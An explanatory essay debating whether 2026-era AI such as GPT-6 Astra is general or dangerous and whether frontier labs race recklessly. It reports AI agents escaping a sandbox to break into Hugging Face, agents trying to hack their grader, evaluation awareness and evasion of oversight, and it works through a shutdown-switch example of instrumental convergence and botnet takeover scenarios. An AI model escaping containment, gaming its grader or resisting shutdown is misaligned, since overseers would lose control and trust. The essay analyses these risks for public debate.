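# Is Today's AI General or Dangerous, and Are Its Makers Racing Recklessly?

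## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with broad, human-level competence. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He ended the briefing by welcoming them to "the AGI era" (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Just over a week later Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. "Building it too fast is reckless," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

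The background to both statements was an incident in July. AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching outside systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Some prominent researchers took this as a warning about AI systems getting out of control. Others blamed bad engineering and saw a great deal of hysteria in the reaction.

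Brockman was talking about what a system can do and Amodei about how fast an industry should move, so they did not contradict each other. Much of the public argument treats these as one subject. As a result, people who doubt the AGI claim seem to be defending the companies, and critics of the companies seem to be vouching for their products.

### General, dangerous, responsible

It helps to ask separately whether a system is general, whether it is dangerous, and whether its makers behave responsibly.

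Generality is a matter of breadth, though definitions also differ on how much autonomy, learning and economic effect they require. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two requirements, wide competence and the ability to work without a person directing every step. It also notes that OpenAI made no formal AGI claim in its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly dismissed AGI as at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind one of the benchmarks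 OpenAI cited, does not call Astra AGI either.

An AI system's danger does not depend on how general it is. A program that could only find flaws in well-defended software would fall far short of AGI but could still do enormous damage if misused. A broadly competent office assistant might do very little damage.

Responsibility is about how people act. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road is reckless even if nobody gets hurt, and a careful team can work with something lethal, as virologists do.

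People combine the answers in different ways. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that today's systems are general or heading there. In a lecture in Paris on 16 September, he described language models as very limited and no viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He does not fear them either, according to the headline of his interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He does not defend the laboratories, though. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports his view of the July break-in: the agents did what OpenAI had asked of them, the sandboxes were full of holes, and OpenAI could have prevented it.

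Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shares LeCun's view of the danger but rejects nearly all the reasoning behind it. He calls Astra AGI and says AGI arrived in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Yet he puts the chance of an AI doomsday at zero and calls executives who warn of one "irresponsible", as Hong reported in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026).

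OpenAI's Brockman thinks AGI is here, and the company rates Astra as dangerous in one field, cybersecurity. It released the model anyway, saying that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*).

| Who | Is today's AI general? | Is it dangerous? | Do its makers behave responsibly? |
|---|---|---|---|
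| Yann LeCun | No | No | They are poor at security and they frighten the public |
| Jensen Huang | Yes | No | Those who predict doom do not |
| Greg Brockman, for OpenAI | Yes, in his personal view | Yes, in cybersecurity | Yes, given the safeguards |
| Amodei | His argument does not need the label | Yes, and more so within months | The industry is moving too fast |

LeCun, Huang and Amodei disagree about what "responsible" means, which the last column doesn't show. LeCun applies the word to engineering and public statements, Huang only to public statements, and Amodei to the speed of development. The table also omits the coherent position that today's AI is dangerous though not general, and that its makers are careless with it.

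### How a language model becomes an agent

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, engineers feed the network an immense quantity of text. At each point in the text, the network computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the network can produce fluent text and has also gained a good deal of knowledge and some skill at solving problems.

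The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming jobs, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person, an ordinary program or another model. The algorithm then adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, which is why OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that "AI is grown, more than designed" (quoted in Tom's Hardware). A known weakness of the method is that the score only approximates what the engineers want, so training can reinforce ways of earning it that they never intended. According to Amodei, OpenAI's agents tried in July to hack into the grader that was evaluating them.

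OpenAI trained Astra in its largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised processors in Texas. Fried also reported that OpenAI had for the first time given other models a significant role in supervising the training.

Up to this point the product only turns text into text. It becomes an agent when engineers add a harness, ordinary software that passes information to the model and carries out its instructions. Suppose a user wants to book a tennis court for Saturday. The model produces an instruction to open a booking page. The harness opens the page and returns its contents as text, the model produces the next click, and the loop continues until the court is booked or something breaks. This requires the model to pursue one goal through many decisions and corrections. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model does this kind of work. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7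 per cent on it and needed 75 minutes for each task, according to Business Standard, while Astra raised the score to 72.6 per cent and cut the time to about 40 minutes.

An AI agent's mistakes can do harm more directly than a chatbot's. A chatbot's mistake is a false sentence that the reader may or may not act on, but an agent may already have deleted a file or attacked a server.

### Ability, tendency and time

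Two people can disagree about how dangerous the same agent is because one is thinking of what it can do and the other of what it tends to do. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, either because someone misuses it or because the system acts against its operators' intent. Researchers usually call a system's tendency to use an ability in that way its propensity, or misalignment when the tendency runs against what the operators want.

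OpenAI says that Astra can discover unknown software flaws and turn them into working attacks on well-protected systems. OpenAI also tested it in a scenario similar to the Hugging Face breach, with safety checks switched off. Astra never broke its rules in that scenario, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke them nearly half the time, according to Hindustan Times. So the newer model appears to be more capable of doing harm but less likely to do it on its own.

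The second half of that finding deserves less confidence than the first. A successful attack proves that a model can carry one out, but good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere. The test was also the company's own, and models may show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Fried reported that OpenAI has also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. Even if a model behaves well, that doesn't protect against people who want to misuse it.

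The disputants also focus on different time frames. Amodei concedes that the July incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries about a future swarm with the same misalignment and greater capability, which he thinks could within 6 to 12 months take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This extrapolation assumes that capability keeps climbing at its recent rate and that alignment fails to keep up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, looked further ahead and warned that AI could kill all of humanity by the end of the decade. Martin reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed this warning.

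Showing that today's models are clumsy does not answer either warning. LeCun's reply is stronger because he argues that even better versions of this technology would not lead to the feared systems. Others object to the vocabulary. Long-range warnings often involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that this is a science-fiction term and does harm once it dominates public discussion.

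### Laboratories, frameworks and races

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the standard examples, with Meta and xAI close behind. Despite the name, these are large commercial firms. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering.

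These companies make most of their safety promises in documents they write themselves. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and a capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's framework is called the Preparedness Framework. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release for more safety testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. These are real constraints, but OpenAI set the threshold, measured the model against it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Critics and defenders of the laboratories interpret that arrangement very differently.

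"Race" can mean a contest between companies or between states. Martin compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Two firms might both prefer that both slow down, but each would gain by continuing while the other slowed and would lose by slowing alone. Without some assurance that the other will slow too, both continue. Investors add to the pressure to continue, since AI stocks fell in the week after the calls for restraint.

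The contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, has the same structure but is harder to restrain. A government can in principle bind all the companies on its territory by law, but no authority can bind rival governments, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. The two contests also reinforce each other, because a company can cite a foreign rival as a reason not to slow down. Amodei argues that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers. He hopes to turn the commercial contest into what he calls a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety.

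He now proposes pacing, a deliberate and coordinated slowing of frontier development, rather than a halt. Martin attributes this preference to fatalism in the industry. On this view, if someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, an indefinite pause looks impractical, and the realistic hope is to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up.

### What "reckless" means

In everyday speech, "reckless" means little more than "too risky for my taste". The legal definition is more exact, and it is a useful standard even outside court. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so grossly deviates from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. The definition covers companies as well as individuals, where relevant.

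Recklessness differs from knowing harm and from negligence in how aware a person is of the risk. Someone who is practically certain that harm will follow acts knowingly, which is worse, while someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent. By this standard, the AI executives who warn most loudly of danger have supplied evidence of their own awareness, whereas a builder who sincerely saw no danger could be negligent at most. Civil law can be stricter about people who saw no danger. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2022) template jury instructions extend recklessness to a defendant who "had reason to know" the facts that created the risk, although the conduct must also have made death or serious injury highly likely.

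The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* shows that how large a risk must be to count as substantial varies from place to place. For offences against the person, Victoria requires that the accused foresaw harm as probable. In New South Wales a foreseen possibility is enough, except for murder. Under English law, a person is reckless if they were aware of a risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to them. A developer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in twenty would probably not be reckless under the Victorian test but could well be under the English one. Some Australian scholars hold that the threshold depends on the social value of the conduct, so that for a worthless activity almost any risk above a bare logical possibility is substantial. On that view, deciding whether AI's risks are substantial requires first deciding how much good the technology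 does.

Most of the argument about the laboratories will be over whether the risks they take are justified. The chief drafter of the Model Penal Code gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that is very likely to kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon is not reckless, even though the risk is enormous. Defenders of the laboratories argue similarly when they point to the diseases that AI might cure, or to the rivals who would build it anyway. The comparison holds only if no safer course is open, so the feasibility of a coordinated slowdown matters to blame as well as policy. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that a surgeon can usually ask for the patient's consent. In the passage reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the drafter lists the factors to weigh, which are the nature and degree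 of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances known to the actor, and leaves it to a jury to decide whether the conduct deserves condemnation.

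## The case that current AI is not AGI, and how its holders divide over danger

Many people who reject Brockman's claim about Astra also think that fear of AI is overblown, but the second view does not follow from the first. Concluding that a system is not dangerous because it is not AGI requires a further premise, such as that only a general system could do grave harm.

The best-known sceptics give different reasons for doubting that AI is dangerous. LeCun says that today's systems are too limited to control anyone, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can make AI safe step by step. Michael I. Jordan relies on good engineering and thinks the usual argument for superintelligence is fiction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI gains power only as fast as institutions hand it over. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is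 an exception, because he thinks current AI is neither general nor safe.

### Why LeCun thinks language models are a dead end

LeCun grants that language models are useful and that people will pay for them, as he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*. What he denies is that they lead to human-level intelligence. His argument starts from how they learn:

1. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text.
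2. This works where the next piece is fairly predictable, as in language, code and mathematics. Most of the physical world is far less predictable.
3. Intelligence requires an understanding of the world, including the ability to predict what one's own actions will lead to.
4. So a language model lacks a basic part of intelligence, and more text and more computing power will not supply it.

A language model can give a probability to each of the perhaps hundred thousand word-pieces that could come next in a text. But the next second of video from a busy crossroads could unfold in more ways than any computer could list, and most of the differences, such as the flicker of leaves, don't matter. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, is working on a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which predicts a compressed description of what comes next and leaves out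 unpredictable detail. LeCun hopes this will lead to a world model, an internal model of how things behave that a system can use to try out an action before taking it. He may well be right, but his company depends on this approach working.

LeCun's evidence is the state of robotics. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old does without training. He added that there are no "level five" self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He concluded that understanding language "turns out to be easy" but understanding the real world does not, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). The teenager has spent some sixteen years watching things move before the first driving lesson, and LeCun thinks language models lack that experience.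 In his view, people overlook this gap because fluent language fools them into thinking the systems are smart, according to Brown University's report on his talk there, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

The first step is the weakest, because next-word prediction describes only pre-training. Reinforcement learning then gives a model some practice with consequences, at least inside a computer. LeCun could answer that this method works best in software, where a program can easily check results millions of times, and that nobody can do this for cooking dinner or calming a patient. That seems a fair answer, but it makes his claim depend on which kinds of practice are practical, and that can change.

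*얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun said in Seoul that current AI only reproduces knowledge humans have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter more to the question of danger than the rule does, because breaking into computers is software work, and OpenAI rates Astra as critical in that field. Someone could accept LeCun's whole argument and still expect serious damage from a system that can't load a dishwasher. To rule out such damage, he needs a further claim. The one he made in Seoul, that AI is not smart enough to control humanity, addresses only a takeover, and an attack on a hospital network would not require that kind of control.

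### Models that write down the rules of a game

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a more direct objection to the architecture argument. This benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by trial and error. The foundation found that Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each environment worked. For one environment, it recorded the current level, a hub's orientation and the lengths of several mechanisms, and matched each operation to an exact control. The foundation called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen, in posts reproduced in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). A language model that could not model unfamiliar worlds at all should not have been able to write such notes.

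For nearly a decade, Marcus has campaigned for systems that build explicit models out of symbols and rules, often despite considerable hostility from other researchers. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product doing so, but he did not conclude that Astra is AGI. He cares most about how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI knew. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to run into "loads of problems" with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts, but not sceptics, had seen the model before its release.

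It is less clear that the finding weakens LeCun's argument. Marcus uses "world model" to mean explicit statements that a program can manipulate, while LeCun uses it to mean a learned sense of how physical things behave. A puzzle with a few controls and mechanisms of fixed length is much more like computer code than like a physical setting such as a kitchen. LeCun already concedes that current AI can handle code, so he could accept the whole result and keep his argument.

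Astra's robotics results challenge his view more strongly. In the weeks after the release, people had Astra slice cucumbers, move blocks, drive a car around a parking lot and, with a cheap robot arm, paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of models that companies and institutes had built specifically for robots, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Earlier general-purpose language models mostly gave high-level instructions and left the movements to another program, but Astra can specify the exact positions the gripper should move to.

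It also has to stop for seconds at a time to work out its next movement, which is far too slow for most robot tasks, and it reacts poorly to sudden changes. One doctoral student told Understanding Robots that the model was "not very useful" at present, but said its abilities had shocked people in the field. Internet demonstrations also tend to show the attempts that worked. So LeCun's examples still hold, since a car creeping around a parking lot is a long way from level five. But he predicted that more language-model training would not close the gap, and a model built mainly for other purposes has closed some of it.

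Marcus's forecast has held up reasonably well so far. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that it solves extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's judgement, though he adds that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

### Would a machine want to take over?

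LeCun has another argument, which does not depend on how intelligent machines become. He has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover for years, and in 2023 he called the threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, gives his reasoning most clearly. It argues that people associate intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two go together in humans. We descend from social primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals rise in the hierarchy and leave more offspring, so we evolved both traits. Machines have no such ancestry, they argue, and will have whatever goals their builders give them, and the builders have no reason to include a desire for power.

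Those who give the standard reply accept all of this. Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any other goal. A system with nearly any goal will get further if it has more money and computing power, and if nobody changes its goal or switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

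A calculation based on an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued the point with LeCun in 2019, shows how this works. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing otherwise, and there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it first disables the switch, losing 0.01 points for the delay, its expected score is 0.99. A robot that maximises its score will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival and it bears no ill will towards anyone. In this example, it will do so whenever the points lost by disabling the switch are less than the probability of being switched off.

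LeCun answered that no competent engineer would build such a robot. The engineer would add a safeguard to the goal and keep a way of adding more when something unexpected came up. The arithmetic partly supports him. A penalty of 0.1 points for touching the switch lowers the expected score from disabling it to 0.89, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

This penalty covers only the switch. The robot could still lock the kitchen door, or set off while the owner is in the shower. Engineers can add a penalty for each of these too, and with a coffee robot they would probably succeed, since its failures do little harm and are easy to spot. LeCun and his critics disagree about whether engineers could do the same with a system that can find more workarounds than they can. Today's models present another difficulty. Their goals come out of training, so engineers have no formula to add a penalty to,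 and a model may end up simply doing whatever its grader rewards. thezvi says, for example, that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, whether or not the user wanted it.

Some mathematics supports the reply, but it proves less than people sometimes claim. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of simplified decision problems, most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open, which usually means staying switched on. The theorem applies to perfect planners, which trained networks are not. Many of today's models also pursue one task for a few hours and then stop, so they have little use for power. A system that has a reason to resist shutdown may also lack the ability to do so.

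So the instrumental argument refutes the claim that machines are safe because they lack ambition, but it doesn't show that any existing machine is about to seize power. LeCun's confidence has to rest on the systems being weak or the engineers being good. The argument was still going on this autumn, when Shapira spent part of the episode *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* on the psychologist Steven Pinker, who separates intelligence from ambition much as LeCun does.

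### Jets and chemical plants

LeCun uses aircraft to explain how good the engineers need to be. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. According to 박, he added that AI improves gradually and in many fields at different times, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity. The comparison has force because engineers made jet engines safer by running them on test stands, studying the failures and redesigning the parts, without first proving on paper that they were safe to fly. After some decades, flying had become one of the safest ways to travel.

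Aviation had two advantages that AI may lack. First, even a terrible crash does limited damage and leaves wreckage for investigators to study, while a program that spreads over the internet has no such natural limit. Second, airlines never had sole charge of their own standards, because outside authorities certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

LeCun himself says the "proper standards" in his comparison are missing. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Jordan agrees about the engineering but prefers a comparison with chemistry. He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. He thinks OpenAI did roughly that by running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let its agents act freely. Both men therefore believe that a careful industry could make AI safe and that an important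 part of the present industry isn't careful. Their view is a reason for optimism about the technology but rather weak reassurance about next year, because next year's systems will come from the companies they are criticising.

Jordan's more distinctive argument is against the supposed route to superintelligence. By his account, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, believes that we have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon and make as many copies as we like, and will get exponential growth and then superintelligence by pooling what the copies learn. Jordan told Cerf that none of these steps is credible. His objection to the first is well supported, since neuroscientists are nowhere near a full account of the brain. The step about copying looks much stronger. Companies already run identical copies of one trained network on thousands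 of machines, and during training they routinely combine what many copies have learned from different data. Whether this leads to runaway growth is uncertain, but the argument could be worth answering even without its claim about the brain.

Jordan would rather talk about AI as an economic and social phenomenon. He sees many companies usefully building AI into their work, but he doubts that the personal assistant OpenAI promises is important enough to justify what the company is spending. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view and base an argument about risk on it.

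### How fast institutions hand over power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it over decades, as they adopted those technologies, and to stay in control throughout, not because they think it unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from progress in useful products, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little for decades, until they rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers.

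They expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is software made by the health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious, so a system has to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones.

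Their central distinction is between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have a great deal of power because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains have grown. An AI system likewise gets power mainly when people give it access and authority, which they can do in stages, with audits, fail-safes and no more permissions than the job needs. So the pair do not much care whether Astra deserves to be called AGI. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argued that a company's announcement of AGI would not help businesses or governments decide what to do next, because no threshold of capability brings sudden effects on the world. They contrasted this with the first atomic bomb test, which was a real milestone because everyone could see what had changed.

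The argument works well for AI that people choose to install, but less well for AI that harms people who never chose to use it. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break in, and a criminal with a capable model does not have to wait for hospitals to reform their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the best defences against misuse lie downstream of the model. Against phishing, for example, email filters do more good than trying to stop a model from writing persuasive messages. In cybersecurity, they add, defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. That requires defenders to act quickly, but Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory is that organisations are slow, and a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also be slow to repair its software.

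In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they joined several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, to list what the two camps agree on. The points of agreement include that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future, and that alignment remains unsolved. The normal-technology camp's calm therefore depends on its forecast of the pace of development and adoption, and evidence of a much faster pace should disturb it.

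### Neither general nor safe

Marcus agrees with LeCun that Astra is not AGI. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), Marcus objected when Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus said that Huang had not defined the term, and that Astra falls short of the usual definitions because strength in areas such as programming is not general ability.

Marcus draws nearly the opposite lesson from this. At a conference in December 2025, he called language models a rehearsal for AGI and complained that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). LeCun said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune a language model not to give dangerous answers. If Marcus is right, such training leaves a model unreliable, and the shortcomings that keep it from being AGI also make it harder to trust. A system that understands the world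 poorly may not understand what its instructions are meant to protect. Marcus also found Astra's novelty unsettling. He wrote in September that not knowing how it works made him less sure of what it could do and what new risks it might bring.

On extinction, though, he sides with LeCun about the near future. After Coxon's warning became a television story, Marcus (2026) argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that machines are not trying to take over the world and will not be soon. He added that they are not superintelligent yet, although he presumes they eventually will be, and that even a superintelligent machine with a motive would still need some way to kill every human. He has never seen anyone in the extinction camp work through that last step carefully, and he found it the weak part of the best attempt he knows, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If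 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He thinks the book's supporters underestimate people and know little about how wars work.

This last objection is a good one against a forecast of total extinction but a much weaker one against forecasts of catastrophe, since a machine or its user could do immense damage without killing everybody. Marcus doesn't dispute this. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause in AI development, but did not sign a statement on extinction risk that Altman and others supported two months later. He asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on the technology at all.

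That remains Marcus's main charge against the companies. He accepts Coxon's testimony that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic sincerely fear what they are building, and notes that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Marcus thinks they are wrong about the timing, but he finds it terrifying that they have persuaded themselves it is acceptable to carry on. He called Coxon's account a plausible view of "self-indulgent and dangerous thought processes" at two leading laboratories, in a passage reproduced in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

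He worries about harms less dramatic than extinction. One is the concentration of power in a few companies. He thinks people who predict doom have made this worse, because every warning that AI could kill everyone brings in more investment. That is difficult to prove, since the companies' growing sales could also have attracted investors. He has also drawn attention to the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that AI is leading mathematicians to share less of their work with one another, which could happen without AGI or a rogue machine.

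Marcus and LeCun disagree most clearly about what governments should do. On 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus argued that self-regulation is "not enough", according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). LeCun fears that the large companies will use regulation to shut out smaller ones, and in November he accused Amodei of hyping the dangers to get openly available models banned, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*. Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban.

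## The case that frontier laboratories are racing recklessly

Marcus's main charge against the companies, that their staff fear what they are building and carry on anyway, is also central to the case that they are reckless. Most people who make that case fear the technology far more than he does. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, and they expect AI systems to do much of the research that gets them there.
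2. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe.
3. Many of the companies' own leaders and researchers say so, and some put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more.
4. They go ahead because they expect their rivals to go ahead.
5. The people who would bear the risk, which means everyone, have not agreed to it.

This argument can hold even if today's models could not kill everybody. The claims about superintelligence and its safety concern later systems, and the other claims describe how people are behaving now. Today's models are relevant only as evidence of where the technology is heading and how well its makers control it.

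If the premises are true, they meet most of the requirements in the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness. The insiders' statements show that the builders know of a risk, but those statements are evidence that the risk is real only if the insiders are good judges of it.

### Why control might fail

Reinforcement learning works only if the grader can tell good work from bad. If a system rewrites its own training code in ways no expert can follow, the grader can only reward what looks good. Evaluation awareness, a system's ability to tell when it is being tested, weakens tests in a similar way, and engineers can't yet reliably read a network's goals from its numbers. The present methods therefore rely on people being able to check a system's work, which they would struggle to do with a superintelligence.

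The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is the most pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI ability isn't limited to the human level and that a system able to rewrite itself may not keep the goals it was trained to have, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Their colleague Aaron Scher told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington state, that superintelligence built with current methods and current understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". That claim leaves open how likely better methods are to arrive in time.

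Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, similarly expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). He also sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). He had just joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, so he evidently thinks someone can hold these views and still help run a laboratory.

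Hinton told the BBC that humans should be cautious because they have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. Bengio worries most about systems that act as well as answer questions. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

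Something like Hinton's version is enough to support the charge of recklessness. A company that builds a machine without knowing whether it will be controllable takes a serious risk, even if everything turns out well.

### A resignation and a reply

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called joining that race a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack", meaning its internal chat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits,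 Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Coxon claimed that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it is fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. But he fears that it will, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners in overseeing its models. He added that Anthropic's "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead. His testimony is therefore good evidence about motives inside the company but not evidence that it has already broken its own rules, and his charge that Anthropic is irresponsible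 is a judgment of the whole undertaking.

He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he gains nothing by exaggerating the power of its models, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. Among the reasons he gave in the same interview are that models are improving faster while becoming harder to monitor, and that evaluation awareness is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. He regards events like the Hugging Face break-in as warning shots. But he told CNN there is no risk of extinction "right now", because the worst current models can do is hack into something and perhaps badly damage infrastructure.

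Hubinger made the same distinction when he publicly backed Coxon. In his full statement, reproduced in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He called the risk from present models low but was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with ever less human work.

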